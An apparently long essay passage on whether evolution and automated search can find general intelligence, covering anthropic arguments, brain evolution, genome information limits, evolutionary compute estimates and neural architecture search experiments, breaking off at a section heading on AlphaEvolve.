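Suppose that many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and that small improvements lead all the way from primitive nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life would then eventually have intelligent inhabitants. Suppose instead that workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligent life. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, because no one exists to ask on planets where it didn't. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

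How badly it damages the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which they illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample of everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so she should put the probability of heads at 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her own existence favours hypotheses with more people. Tails has a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely again.

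With the second assumption, the evolutionary argument is very strong. Someone who starts out undecided should think intelligence is about 10^1000 times as likely to be easy to evolve as hard, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. But this conclusion depends very little on biology, and anyone who gives any chance at all to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must, under the same assumption, be certain of it. Without the assumption, we can't infer the odds of intelligence evolving from our own ancestors' success, so we have to look for events that observers were not bound to find in their past.

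### Intelligence outside the human line

The evolution of clever animals outside the human line is an event of this kind, since people could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that evolving brains like these from early nervous systems was not extremely hard.

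The inference works only if these brains evolved separately, and biologists disputed for decades whether those of birds and mammals did. Mammals have a neocortex, a layered outer sheet of the brain that anatomists long considered necessary for advanced thought. Birds instead have clumps of neurons in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Because the two regions have similar circuits, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the regions grow from different areas, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

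Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes several studies, published in *Science* that February, that combined the two kinds of evidence. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits of birds and mammals looked very similar but had formed at different times, in a different order and in different parts of the brain. Bastienne Zaremba's team compared birds with lizards and mice and found that similar circuits were made of different types of neurons.

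The independence was not complete. Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, reports that birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons that other vertebrates have, while birds' excitatory neurons, which pass information on, evolved in their own way. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. The title that García-Moreno's research centre, Achucarro, gives for his paper refers specifically to sensory circuits, so the paper is better evidence about perception than about planning.

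Even so, selection seems to have reached similar circuits by two routes, which would be surprising if it had needed extraordinary luck each time. The similarity may also mean that only a few arrangements work, at least with vertebrate parts. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that vertebrates have limited freedom in how they generate an intelligent brain. Octopus brains look nothing like ours, though they too are made of neurons.

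In lecture slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may already have had, by exceptional luck, a nervous system that was easy to extend. Nervous systems evolved only once, so we can't tell from the animal record how much luck that took. A crow's brain may also be a dead end, like a chess program that plays superbly but is no help in building a general intelligence. However, the lack of a second human-level species is only weak evidence of difficulty, because the first one tends to occupy the niche and drive its competitors to extinction.

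The time at which intelligence evolved on Earth gives some evidence about how many hard steps it required. A step is hard if its average waiting time is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If n hard steps must happen in sequence, and all of them happen within that period, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction f of it is f^n. Earth may have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so f is 0.8. For seven hard steps the chance is 21 percent, as Hanson calculated in 1998. For 20 steps it is about 1 percent, and for 100 it is 2 in 10 billion. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

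This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. Hanson compared the steps to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. Among the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken about as long to open as one that normally takes a hundred hours. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same dates that intelligence is probably rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, we would not expect it to have taken most of the habitable period.

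### What fits in a genome

The design evolution produced had to fit in a genome, which allows a rough measurement of its length. Nielsen starts with the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, which is roughly 125 million of 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, making the difference 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits, which is about as much information as 25 million words of English.

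Rebuilding the genome would also require knowing where each of these letters belongs. If the differences were scattered at random, recording their positions would take up to 750 million more bits, for a total of about a billion. The relevant number could also be far smaller, since many of the differences may not affect thinking. A larger problem is that any such figure describes the changes to an ape that was already intelligent. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the differences unique to humans. If they lie in what we share with chimpanzees, the safer limit is the whole genome, at 6 billion bits.

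| What one writes down | Bits |
|---|---|
| The 500-line GPT described earlier | 160,000 |
| Half the human–chimpanzee difference, letters only | 125 million |
| The whole difference, with positions | up to about 1 billion |
| The whole human genome | 6 billion |
| A list of which neurons connect to which | about 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Nielsen's coarse description of every connection | about 7 × 10^16 |

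If a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, a list of those connections needs about 37 bits to name the target of each. The full list would hold about 600,000 times as much information as the genome. Genes therefore cannot specify the wiring connection by connection, and must supply rules by which the brain grows and learns.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this restriction the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). He argued that much animal behaviour is innate and that animals are born with structured circuits that let them learn the rest very quickly, so evolution must have compressed those circuits into short rules. Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A small network, standing in for the genome, generated each weight of a much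 larger network from labels on the neurons it connected. They could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks sometimes performed nearly as well before any training as the fully trained originals. On harder problems, the compressed circuits also transferred better to new tasks. Short rules can thus carry a good deal of innate ability, but the researchers found theirs with ordinary gradient-based training, so the experiment does not show that mutation and selection would find them.

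A genome is useless without an egg cell to read it, so the egg adds something to the description, though it is hard to say how much. The choice of programming language in the definition of K raises the same problem. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay discussed below, suspects that parts of the brain's algorithm lie outside the genes, in the machinery that builds the brain. A child also needs years of experience and other people's language, which the genome does not contain, so the bound applies to the innate design and not to an adult mind.

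A design small enough to fit in a genome may still be very hard to find, like a random password. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even 10^40 random trials would be expected to find a specific pattern of only about 133 bits. If Earth were also the one planet in 10^1000 where intelligence evolved, that luck would account for about 3,300 more bits. So if human intelligence depends on even a million specific bits of DNA, evolution must have found nearly all of them by building on partial solutions that were already useful. Many different genomes might have worked, which would reduce the number of bits that had to be right. Evolution also searched among cells and bodies, and an engineer searching through program code may find no comparable series of small improvements.

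### One learning algorithm or many regions

A short genome could contain either one powerful learning rule that the brain applies everywhere or many specialised mechanisms, so we cannot tell which from its size alone. Nielsen's 125 million bits have room for about 780 mechanisms, each as long as the 500-line GPT, which is more than enough for the hundreds of brain regions that Minsky emphasised.

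*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the case for a single rule to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the cortex has much the same simple architecture throughout. On this view, an area of cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and would have handled sound if it had received signals from the ears. The opposing view is that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, in which learning mostly adjusts existing algorithms.

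In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported a direct test of the first view. They rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The visual cortex, according to Nielsen, contains small slabs of neurons called orientation columns, laid out in a kind of map. Each column responds to visual stimuli of a particular orientation. Such columns and a map began to form in the rewired auditory cortex, though the map was less orderly than usual. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions.

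This is impressive evidence that the two areas share a way of organising themselves around their input. But the behavioural tests covered only very crude aspects of vision, and nobody knows how well the animals saw. The experiment also only swapped one sense for another, so it did not test whether the same tissue could learn to plan or use language, where a common algorithm would matter most for general intelligence.

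However, people in every culture share many behaviours, such as music, dance, the use of verbs and pronouns, and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Many abilities also depend on particular areas of the brain, which are in roughly the same place in everyone. Shared behaviour is not decisive evidence, because it might come from a common learning rule at work in similar bodies and societies. But it does suggest that something innate directs what people learn and care about, even if the cortex itself is quite general.

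Birds complicate the anatomical argument. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* notes that birds lack a layered neocortex, yet some make tools, handle abstract numbers and anticipate the future. The layers therefore cannot be essential, though the connections might be. But the connections differ too. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, the input neurons in the bird circuit send signals directly to the striatum, a region involved in preparing movement, and receive more feedback from other neurons than in mammals. If one algorithm underlies both kinds of brain, it must work despite a fair amount of variation in anatomy.

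### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the most ambitious use of this evidence in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that large language models lack. In his account, the human cortex runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm, starting from random settings, across about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. For readers who doubt this, he argues instead from the whole brain, whose algorithm must fit in a small genome and has changed little since humans split from chimpanzees. People with that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which existed on the African savannah.

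On this basis, he guesses that a system of this kind could be trained from scratch to human level on something like a single consumer graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field) might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He expects it to arrive in "probably 5–25 years". He also believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but does not defend this in the essay.

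Byrnes argues that the core can be simple even though nobody has found it, just as a mathematical proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take enormous work to discover. This is surely right, but it makes his position less encouraging for automated search than it may sound, because the hardest thing for a search to find is a short design that shows no promise until it is nearly complete.

Several commenters on the essay disputed this last point. One argued that evolution only makes local changes, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. There might be 20 of them, each hard to work out, and a system with half of them would be a weaker or much more expensive intelligence. Another commenter replied that the order of assembly matters. Engineers developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder engines, but someone who copies a modern engine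 piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes similarly answers that a partial copy of the brain may contain essential parts and still be worse than existing AI at everything it does. Evolution shows that a useful series of steps existed for animals, but researchers who copy the finished brain may not follow it.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, questioned whether the missing part is in the cortex at all. The commenter thought that language models already do roughly what the cortex does but lack what the regions below it do, so general intelligence might be a language model with some additions. Another commenter observed that several rival architectures match the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it. That might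 mean researchers already have the core and gain mostly from scale, or that all these designs share the same limitation.

One reply to Byrnes says that language models took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes them work. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that they went through a long series of improvements largely because they depend on data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not. Nobody can check this until such a system exists. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how new a successor to language models would have to be. Neural networks date from the 1950s and modern deep learning from about 2010, so a successor that kept both would need far less invention than one that started again.

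The biological evidence makes a shared learning rule in the cortex plausible, and it shows that the innate design is much smaller than the finished brain. But it is far from showing that the design is as simple as Byrnes supposes, or that its parts are useless without one another.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

If the neural design is the hard part, a search could skip the first few billion years of life and begin with simple nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what the remaining billion years would cost to simulate. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals, makes 10^25 neurons. To finish in a year, a computer must run them a billion times faster than life. Each neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on how much detail the model includes,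 so the required speed is between

10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34

and

10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44

operations per second. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 as the lower end, a thousand times less than their own inputs imply.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. At the rate of progress they assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, computers would need another 120 to 190 years to catch up.

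Over a full year, these speeds amount to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, according to a figure Byrnes cites from the research group Epoch, and one of his commenters puts a human lifetime of thought at very roughly 3 × 10^23. The last figure is for running a learner whose design already exists. Finding the design by simulated evolution would take at least 10^18 times as many operations.

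An engineered search could avoid much of this computation. A great deal of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. In many environments, the benefits of a better brain did not make up for the extra food it needed or the delay in growing up. Engineers could select for reasoning directly, use a series of gradually harder tests, and score a design without simulating an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to settle whether the search is feasible. Reducing the lower total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves the equivalent of 150 billion GPT-4 training runs, while reducing it by 25 leaves three seconds of work for the supercomputer of 2012.

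The search could also need more computation than estimated. The estimate covers only neurons, but evolution tested them in a physical world that already existed. Simulating a world detailed enough to reward general intelligence might take more computation than simulating the brains inside it. Robots could be tested in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important stages might take millions of years. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through exceptional luck, a faithful repetition would usually fail, and the search would have to simulate many planets.

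Most of the possible reductions in the computation needed depend on people supplying a starting design that already has neurons, a simpler world, or a series of tests that leads towards reasoning. Without such help, a search small enough for engineers to run is unlikely to succeed.

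## Search experiments without language models

By the 1990s, researchers were already running searches far smaller than natural evolution, in which they evolved simple neural networks on computers. The modern work goes by the name of neural architecture search, or NAS, and nearly all of it repeats the same loop:

1. Propose an architecture from the search space.
2. Build the network and train its weights.
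3. Score the network on examples that it did not see in training.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal.

Training the designs takes almost all of the computing time, so most searches rely on a proxy test, a small training run, and assume that the designs that do best in it will also do best at full size. The simplest search algorithm, random search, proposes designs without using earlier results and keeps the best one at the end.

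### The first large searches

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (from four options), and which earlier layers would feed into it. Zoph and Le then trained each resulting network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training.

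The controller learned from these results by moving its own weights θ in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log P(design; θ)

Here R is a reward that rises with accuracy, b is a running average of earlier accuracies, P is the probability the controller gave the design, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises log P fastest. The controller became more likely to repeat its choices if the design beat the recent average, and less likely to repeat them if it fell short.

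This search space contains about 5 × 10^58 designs for 15-layer networks, since each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings and there are 105 pairs of layers to connect or leave unconnected. The controller tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the running time as two weeks and credits the result with reviving the field.

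The best 15-layer network misclassified 5.50 percent of the test images. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they had fixed, and the error fell to 4.47 percent. A human design of about the same size had reached 4.10 percent. The controller's network beat the best human design with a similar structure (3.74 percent) only after they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut its error to 3.65 percent. Another human design still did better, at 3.46 percent. When the controller also had to choose the stride, the distance a filter moves between one position and the next, the result was worse, at 6.01 percent. Zoph and Le attributed this to the larger search space.

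The search had a clearer success with text. The controller designed a recurrent cell, a component that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward, for a language-modelling test called Penn Treebank. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. After at most 15,000 trials in a space of about 6 × 10^16 cells, the best model reached 62.4, below the previous record of 66.0.

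Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used an evolutionary search instead of a controller. Their method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate, changes one connection or one operation in the copy, trains the copy, and discards the oldest network. It discards the oldest rather than the worst because training is noisy. A mediocre architecture sometimes trains unusually well, and in an ordinary genetic algorithm it could stay in the population for the whole run and produce many descendants. When the oldest networks are discarded, an architecture lasts only if copies of it keep training well. Real and colleagues summarise the method as "random search plus selection".

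Each run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. The researchers enlarged the best design by hand and called it AmoebaNet-A. It set a record at the time by correctly classifying 83.9 percent of the images on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 categories. But that version had 469 million weights, more than five times as many as its main rivals. At a comparable size it scored 82.8 percent, about the same as networks from other searches and 1.3 points above the best human design in the comparison.

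These are the kind of results that Clune had in mind when he argued that search would take over the design of architectures. But people had already fixed the outline of every candidate. All the networks were stacks of repeated modules called cells, and the search had to fill in only two kinds of cell. In each kind, it made five combinations. Each combination applied one of eight standard operations to each of two earlier outputs and added the results. The number of ways to do this is

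(720² × 8^10)² ≈ 3 × 10^29

where 720 = 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 counts the choices of inputs. Picking one design out of 3 × 10^29 takes about 98 bits. Everything else in the finished program came from people, including the operations, the stacking of the cells and the method of training.

### Random designs as a yardstick

Both teams at Google found that their methods beat random search in their own comparisons. Later researchers made NAS use much less compute through weight sharing, in which all candidates use a single set of weights, so none has to train from scratch. But they compared their methods with random search less carefully. The team behind ENAS, a leading weight-sharing method, compared it with one random architecture, and the team behind DARTS, another leading method, compared it with eight.

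Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Their program briefly trained many random designs, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 300 designs in two GPU-days, the same budget as DARTS. They also tried random search with weight sharing. The table gives their results on Penn Treebank, where lower scores are better.

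| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| ENAS, as other researchers reproduced it | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 |
| Random search with weight sharing, second run | 56.5 |
| Best human design in the comparison | 54.4 |

Random search with weight sharing got the best result of any search, but its second run was a full point worse than its first, so most of these differences mean little. The human design used a special output layer that would probably have helped the others too. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

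Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker opponent, the average random design. They took eight NAS methods and five sets of images, and for each pairing calculated

100 × (A_method − A_random) / A_random

where A_method is the mean accuracy of the networks that the method found, and A_random is the mean accuracy of random networks from the same search space with the same training. In 13 of the 40 pairings the figure was negative, which means that the search did worse than choosing blindly. The largest improvement was 2.87 percent.

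Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the search space of DARTS. The worst scored 96.18 percent on CIFAR-10, the best 97.56, and the average was 97.03. Even a perfect search among these networks would have gained only about half a point, on average, over picking one at random. The training method mattered more. The simplest and most elaborate methods differed by over three points on the same kind of network. When Yang and colleagues replaced the operations with a deliberately poor selection, the average fell by only 0.18 points.

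If a fraction q of the designs in a space is good enough, the chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that a random trial succeeds, is one in ten, at least one of 30 trials will succeed 96 percent of the time. If q is one in ten million, that falls to about three times in a million, and even odds require about seven million trials. The designers of these search spaces made q very large before any search began. They allowed only operations that already worked well in image networks, and arranged them in cells whose structure experts had refined over several years. In such a space, a clever search algorithm can improve only a little on random search.

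This weakens the claim that search had replaced the designer, but it also bears on how complex a design must be. Within this space, almost any arrangement of good parts does nearly as well at recognising images, so a network for that task does not depend on one intricate arrangement. We cannot safely assume the same of general intelligence, and people had removed most of the bad arrangements in advance. Still, these networks do not resemble the body Yudkowsky describes, with its indispensable organs.

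The same experiments suggest that proxy tests can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the random seed, and about a quarter of all pairs switched order. Many searches change the number of cells between the proxy test and the final network. When Yang and colleagues changed that number instead of the seed, nearly as many pairs switched order, and some architectures moved 18 places. If candidates differ by less than the noise in their scores, a search will often keep the worse one.

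### Programs built from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used no ready-made layers. Its search assembles whole learning algorithms from 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, multiplying a vector by a matrix or drawing a random number. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

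Each candidate is a program with three parts that share a small memory. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. Predict then receives an example, such as an image, and computes an answer. Learn receives the correct answer and may change the memory. Predict and Learn alternate through all the training examples. Finally, Predict runs alone on new examples, and the program's score is its median result across several tasks.

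The main experiment starts with empty programs, while others start with random programs or a working network. The search uses ageing evolution, as did the search that produced AmoebaNet-A, with three kinds of mutation. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one part of a program with random ones, or change a single detail of an instruction, such as where in memory it writes its result.

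To find out how rare good programs are, the researchers generated random ones for linear regression, where the right answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers. They made the search as easy as they could by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program length to that of a known solution. Only one program in 10^7 did better than the standard hand-written method. Evolution found acceptable programs about five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. Good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12. Random search found no solution when the data were nonlinear.

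*AutoML-Zero* used hidden two-layer networks, called teachers, to produce the correct answers for its nonlinear tasks. When a single teacher supplied all the data, evolution found a program that had the teacher's weights written into it and learned nothing. With up to 100 different teachers, no fixed set of weights could work, and evolution found a program with a two-layer network and a correct version of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error.

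The finished program is 14 instructions long. By a rough count, its Predict and Learn parts take about 100 bits to specify in the search's small vocabulary. A blind search for one particular program of that length would need around 10^30 trials. Many variants would work equally well, but far too few for a blind search to have found one, so evolution must have built the program through useful intermediate steps. This is the best evidence so far that search can find a real learning algorithm. However, the researchers had again allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of each part.

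The main experiment lifted most of these restrictions. Learn could now have up to 45 instructions, chosen from 58 operations. Each task was to tell apart two categories of CIFAR-10 images, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. Each run used 10,000 processes for five days, equivalent to 137 years on one processor core. In 13 of 20 runs, the search found an algorithm that beat a plain two-layer network trained by backpropagation.

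The researchers then tested the best program on full-size images, after tuning its constants and giving its rivals the same computing budget.

| Algorithm | Accuracy with two categories of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear method) | 77.65% |
| Two-layer network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

It also did better on three other image datasets. Its advantage came from several techniques that were already known. The program added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy versions of the input together, rescaled each weight update to a fixed length, and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from every step of training. Removing the last technique lowered its score by 4.11 points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16.

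In one recorded run, improvements arrived one at a time, each raising the score before the next appeared. The team credits these intermediate steps for evolution's advantage over random search. EQU evolved in a similar way in Lenski's digital organisms. Lenski's team had to reward eight simpler functions separately, but here a single score was enough because even a crude classifier does somewhat better than guessing.

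Evolution could also adapt an algorithm to the amount of data and training time available. The researchers started some runs from the working two-layer network and gave it only 80 training examples. In 8 of 30 runs, evolution added noise inside the network, a known way to keep it from memorising a small sample, but it did so in none of 30 runs with 800 examples. When training time was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrank during training, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time.

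Success depended heavily on computing power and engineering. In a simplified version of the main experiment, about half the runs beat the plain network with 1,000 processes, a tenth did with 100, and none did with 10. Even with 1,000 processes, no run succeeded until the team improved the search, for example by recognising programs that behave identically and stopping weak ones early. The researchers also had to repair some of the resulting programs, which used a quantity that happened to be a good learning rate on the small tasks but failed on larger images. They found this by reading the code, and replaced the quantity with an adjustable constant.

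The framework also limits what evolution can find. A program handles one example at a time, so it cannot use techniques that compare several examples. It also cannot express convolution. Because it has no loops, evolution must discover every layer of a deep network separately, even when the layers are identical.

### Tasks other than ordinary photographs

The popular search spaces grew out of years of work on recognising photographs, so a stricter test of NAS uses other kinds of data. NAS-Bench-360 is a set of ten tasks whose data include sounds, medical signals, proteins and physical simulations. For each task, it supplies a network that experts designed for that kind of data. The table shows published results collected in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026). WRN (Wide ResNet) is a fixed network for photographs, and GAEA DARTS is a weight-sharing search. Units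 differ between rows, but lower is always better.

| Task | WRN | GAEA DARTS | einspace | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 23.35 | 24.02 | 21.47 | **19.39** |
| Spherical (images on a sphere) | 85.77 | **48.23** | 66.37 | 67.41 |
| NinaPro (muscle signals) | 6.78 | 17.67 | **6.37** | 8.73 |
| FSD50K (sounds) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 | **0.62** |
| Darcy Flow (fluids) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.014 | **0.008** |
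| PSICOV (proteins) | 3.84 | **2.94** | 4.38 | 3.35 |
| Cosmic (telescope images) | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.730 | **0.127** |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.46 | **0.28** |
| Satellite (land use) | 15.49 | **12.51** | 12.55 | 19.80 |
| DeepSEA (DNA) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | **0.30** |

Ericsson and colleagues designed the search space einspace to avoid relying on ready-made cells. It defines networks with a grammar, much as a language's grammar defines its sentences. One rule might turn a "block" into a single operation, two blocks in sequence, or parallel blocks whose outputs merge. Applying a few such rules repeatedly produces a far wider range of networks than a fixed stack of cells allows. But someone still has to design the grammar, as Jeong and colleagues point out. For the table, an evolutionary search of einspace started from the WRN design and tried 500 candidates.

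Each search beat the fixed network on seven of the ten tasks and the expert design on three. The expert designs had the best result on six tasks, GAEA DARTS on three and einspace on one. Search therefore usually improved on a network borrowed from another field, but usually did worse than a design by someone who knew the data. On Cosmic, einspace did much worse than the published result for its own starting design. The search should have been able to return that design unchanged, so some of the gap is probably due to differences in training or to improvements that did not carry over to the test data.

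Unseen NAS comes from a competition whose entrants could not see the data on which the organisers would judge them. The organisers made the data resemble well-known benchmarks in shape and size so that nobody could guess the subject. The tasks include predicting the result of a chess game from the position and identifying the author of a passage from encoded characters. Jeong and colleagues compare results on seven of the tasks with those of ResNet-18, another fixed network for photographs, which had an average error of 26.2 percent. The best of six classical searches on each task averaged 15.0 percent, and the best version of einspace averaged 19.2 percent.

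Both kinds of search beat ResNet-18 on every task. The classical searches beat einspace on five of the seven tasks, including CIFARTile, where each input is a grid of four photographs and the error was 7.72 percent against 37.24. Einspace, the wider space, won on the two language tasks, which have less in common with photographs. Its error in recognising which language a text is in was 2.08 percent, compared with 7.57 for the best classical search and 7.84 for ResNet-18. The averages somewhat overstate the performance of both kinds of search, because they use the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a narrow space helps when it suits the task and a wide space helps when the narrow one does not. AgentNAS, a newer system that uses a language model and reuses both benchmarks, loses to one of these older searches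 on six of the 17 tasks.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

A search can also keep the architecture fixed and look for the learning rule. Oh and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their rule is a neural network that takes a record of an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and computes targets towards which the agent should adjust its behaviour and predictions. Many agents played games while learning by this rule, and gradient descent changed the rule's weights to increase the agents' rewards.

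The team found the rule using a standard set of 57 Atari video games, on which it outperformed all existing rules. It then outperformed leading human-designed methods on ProcGen, a different set of games that the search had not used. A search that used a wider range of games produced a rule that transferred even better. This result is impressive because people had designed learning rules for decades, and the improvement extended to games outside the search.

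People still chose the agent's architecture, the games and their rewards, and the general form of the update. They also specified some of the quantities that an agent had to predict, while the search determined what the others meant. The rule is a set of trained weights, so it can't be written in a few lines as the evolved program for backpropagation can.

### What people supplied to each search

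| Search | Components | Search space | Starting design | Score | Knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le (images) | Convolution, normalisation, skip connections | Layers with a few filter sizes | None | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Positions of pooling layers, extra filters |
| Regularized evolution | Eight standard operations | Two cells in a fixed stack | Random cells | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | The stack, the final size, the training method |
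| *AutoML-Zero* | 65 mathematical operations | Short programs in three parts | Empty programs in the main experiment | Accuracy on small tasks | Repair and tuning of the results |
| einspace | Standard network operations | A grammar | Often a human design | Accuracy on each task | The grammar |
| Oh and colleagues | Agent's network, gradient descent | Rules that one network can represent | Untrained rule | Reward in video games | Form of the update, some of the predictions |

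*AutoML-Zero* had the least help with components and starting design, and its results were the most elementary. After 137 core-years per run, its best program distinguished two kinds of picture slightly better than a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, a method well known since 1986. The program still had no convolution. The searches that set records on ImageNet only had to arrange parts that researchers had taken decades to find.

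People supplied the score in every experiment, and this was easy to do. Accuracy and reward both rise gradually, so a slightly better design usually gets a slightly higher score. No one has a comparable score for general intelligence that would distinguish between two very poor designs.

Computing time may be an even larger obstacle. *AutoML-Zero* could search for programs as rare as one in 10^12 because its tasks were tiny, and a single processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. If each trial instead took an hour of training on one GPU, which is very little for a modern language model, 10^12 trials would take 114 million GPU-years.

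## Search experiments guided by language models

If every trial takes an hour of training, a search can run perhaps a few thousand trials, so it will succeed only if good designs are common among those it tries. The people who built the earlier search spaces made good designs common by leaving out most of the bad ones. A language model can do much the same without a fixed list of operations. It writes each design as ordinary program code, and it has learned what working programs usually look like from a vast amount of published research and software.

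Levin's search suggests a way to measure this help. It gives two programs of the same length equal shares of the computer's time, even if one of them is absurd. A language model gives each program a probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and writes likely programs more often. If q is the total probability of all the designs that would be good enough, the search needs about 1/q trials on average. The number of bits that it still has to find by trial and error is

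log₂(1/q)

If q is one in 10^12, the rarity that *AutoML-Zero* reported even for a trivial task, this comes to 40 bits. If q is one in a thousand, it comes to 10 bits. A 500-line GPT still takes 160,000 bits as plain text, but a model trained on many similar programs can predict most of it, so the search has to find only the design choices that the model does not predict.

The search space also becomes almost unrestricted. *AutoML-Zero* could not express convolution or a loop, while a language model can write either in a line or two and can also write mechanisms that nobody has tried. In practice the space is narrower than the programming language allows, because designs that the model gives a negligible probability will never come up.

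### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

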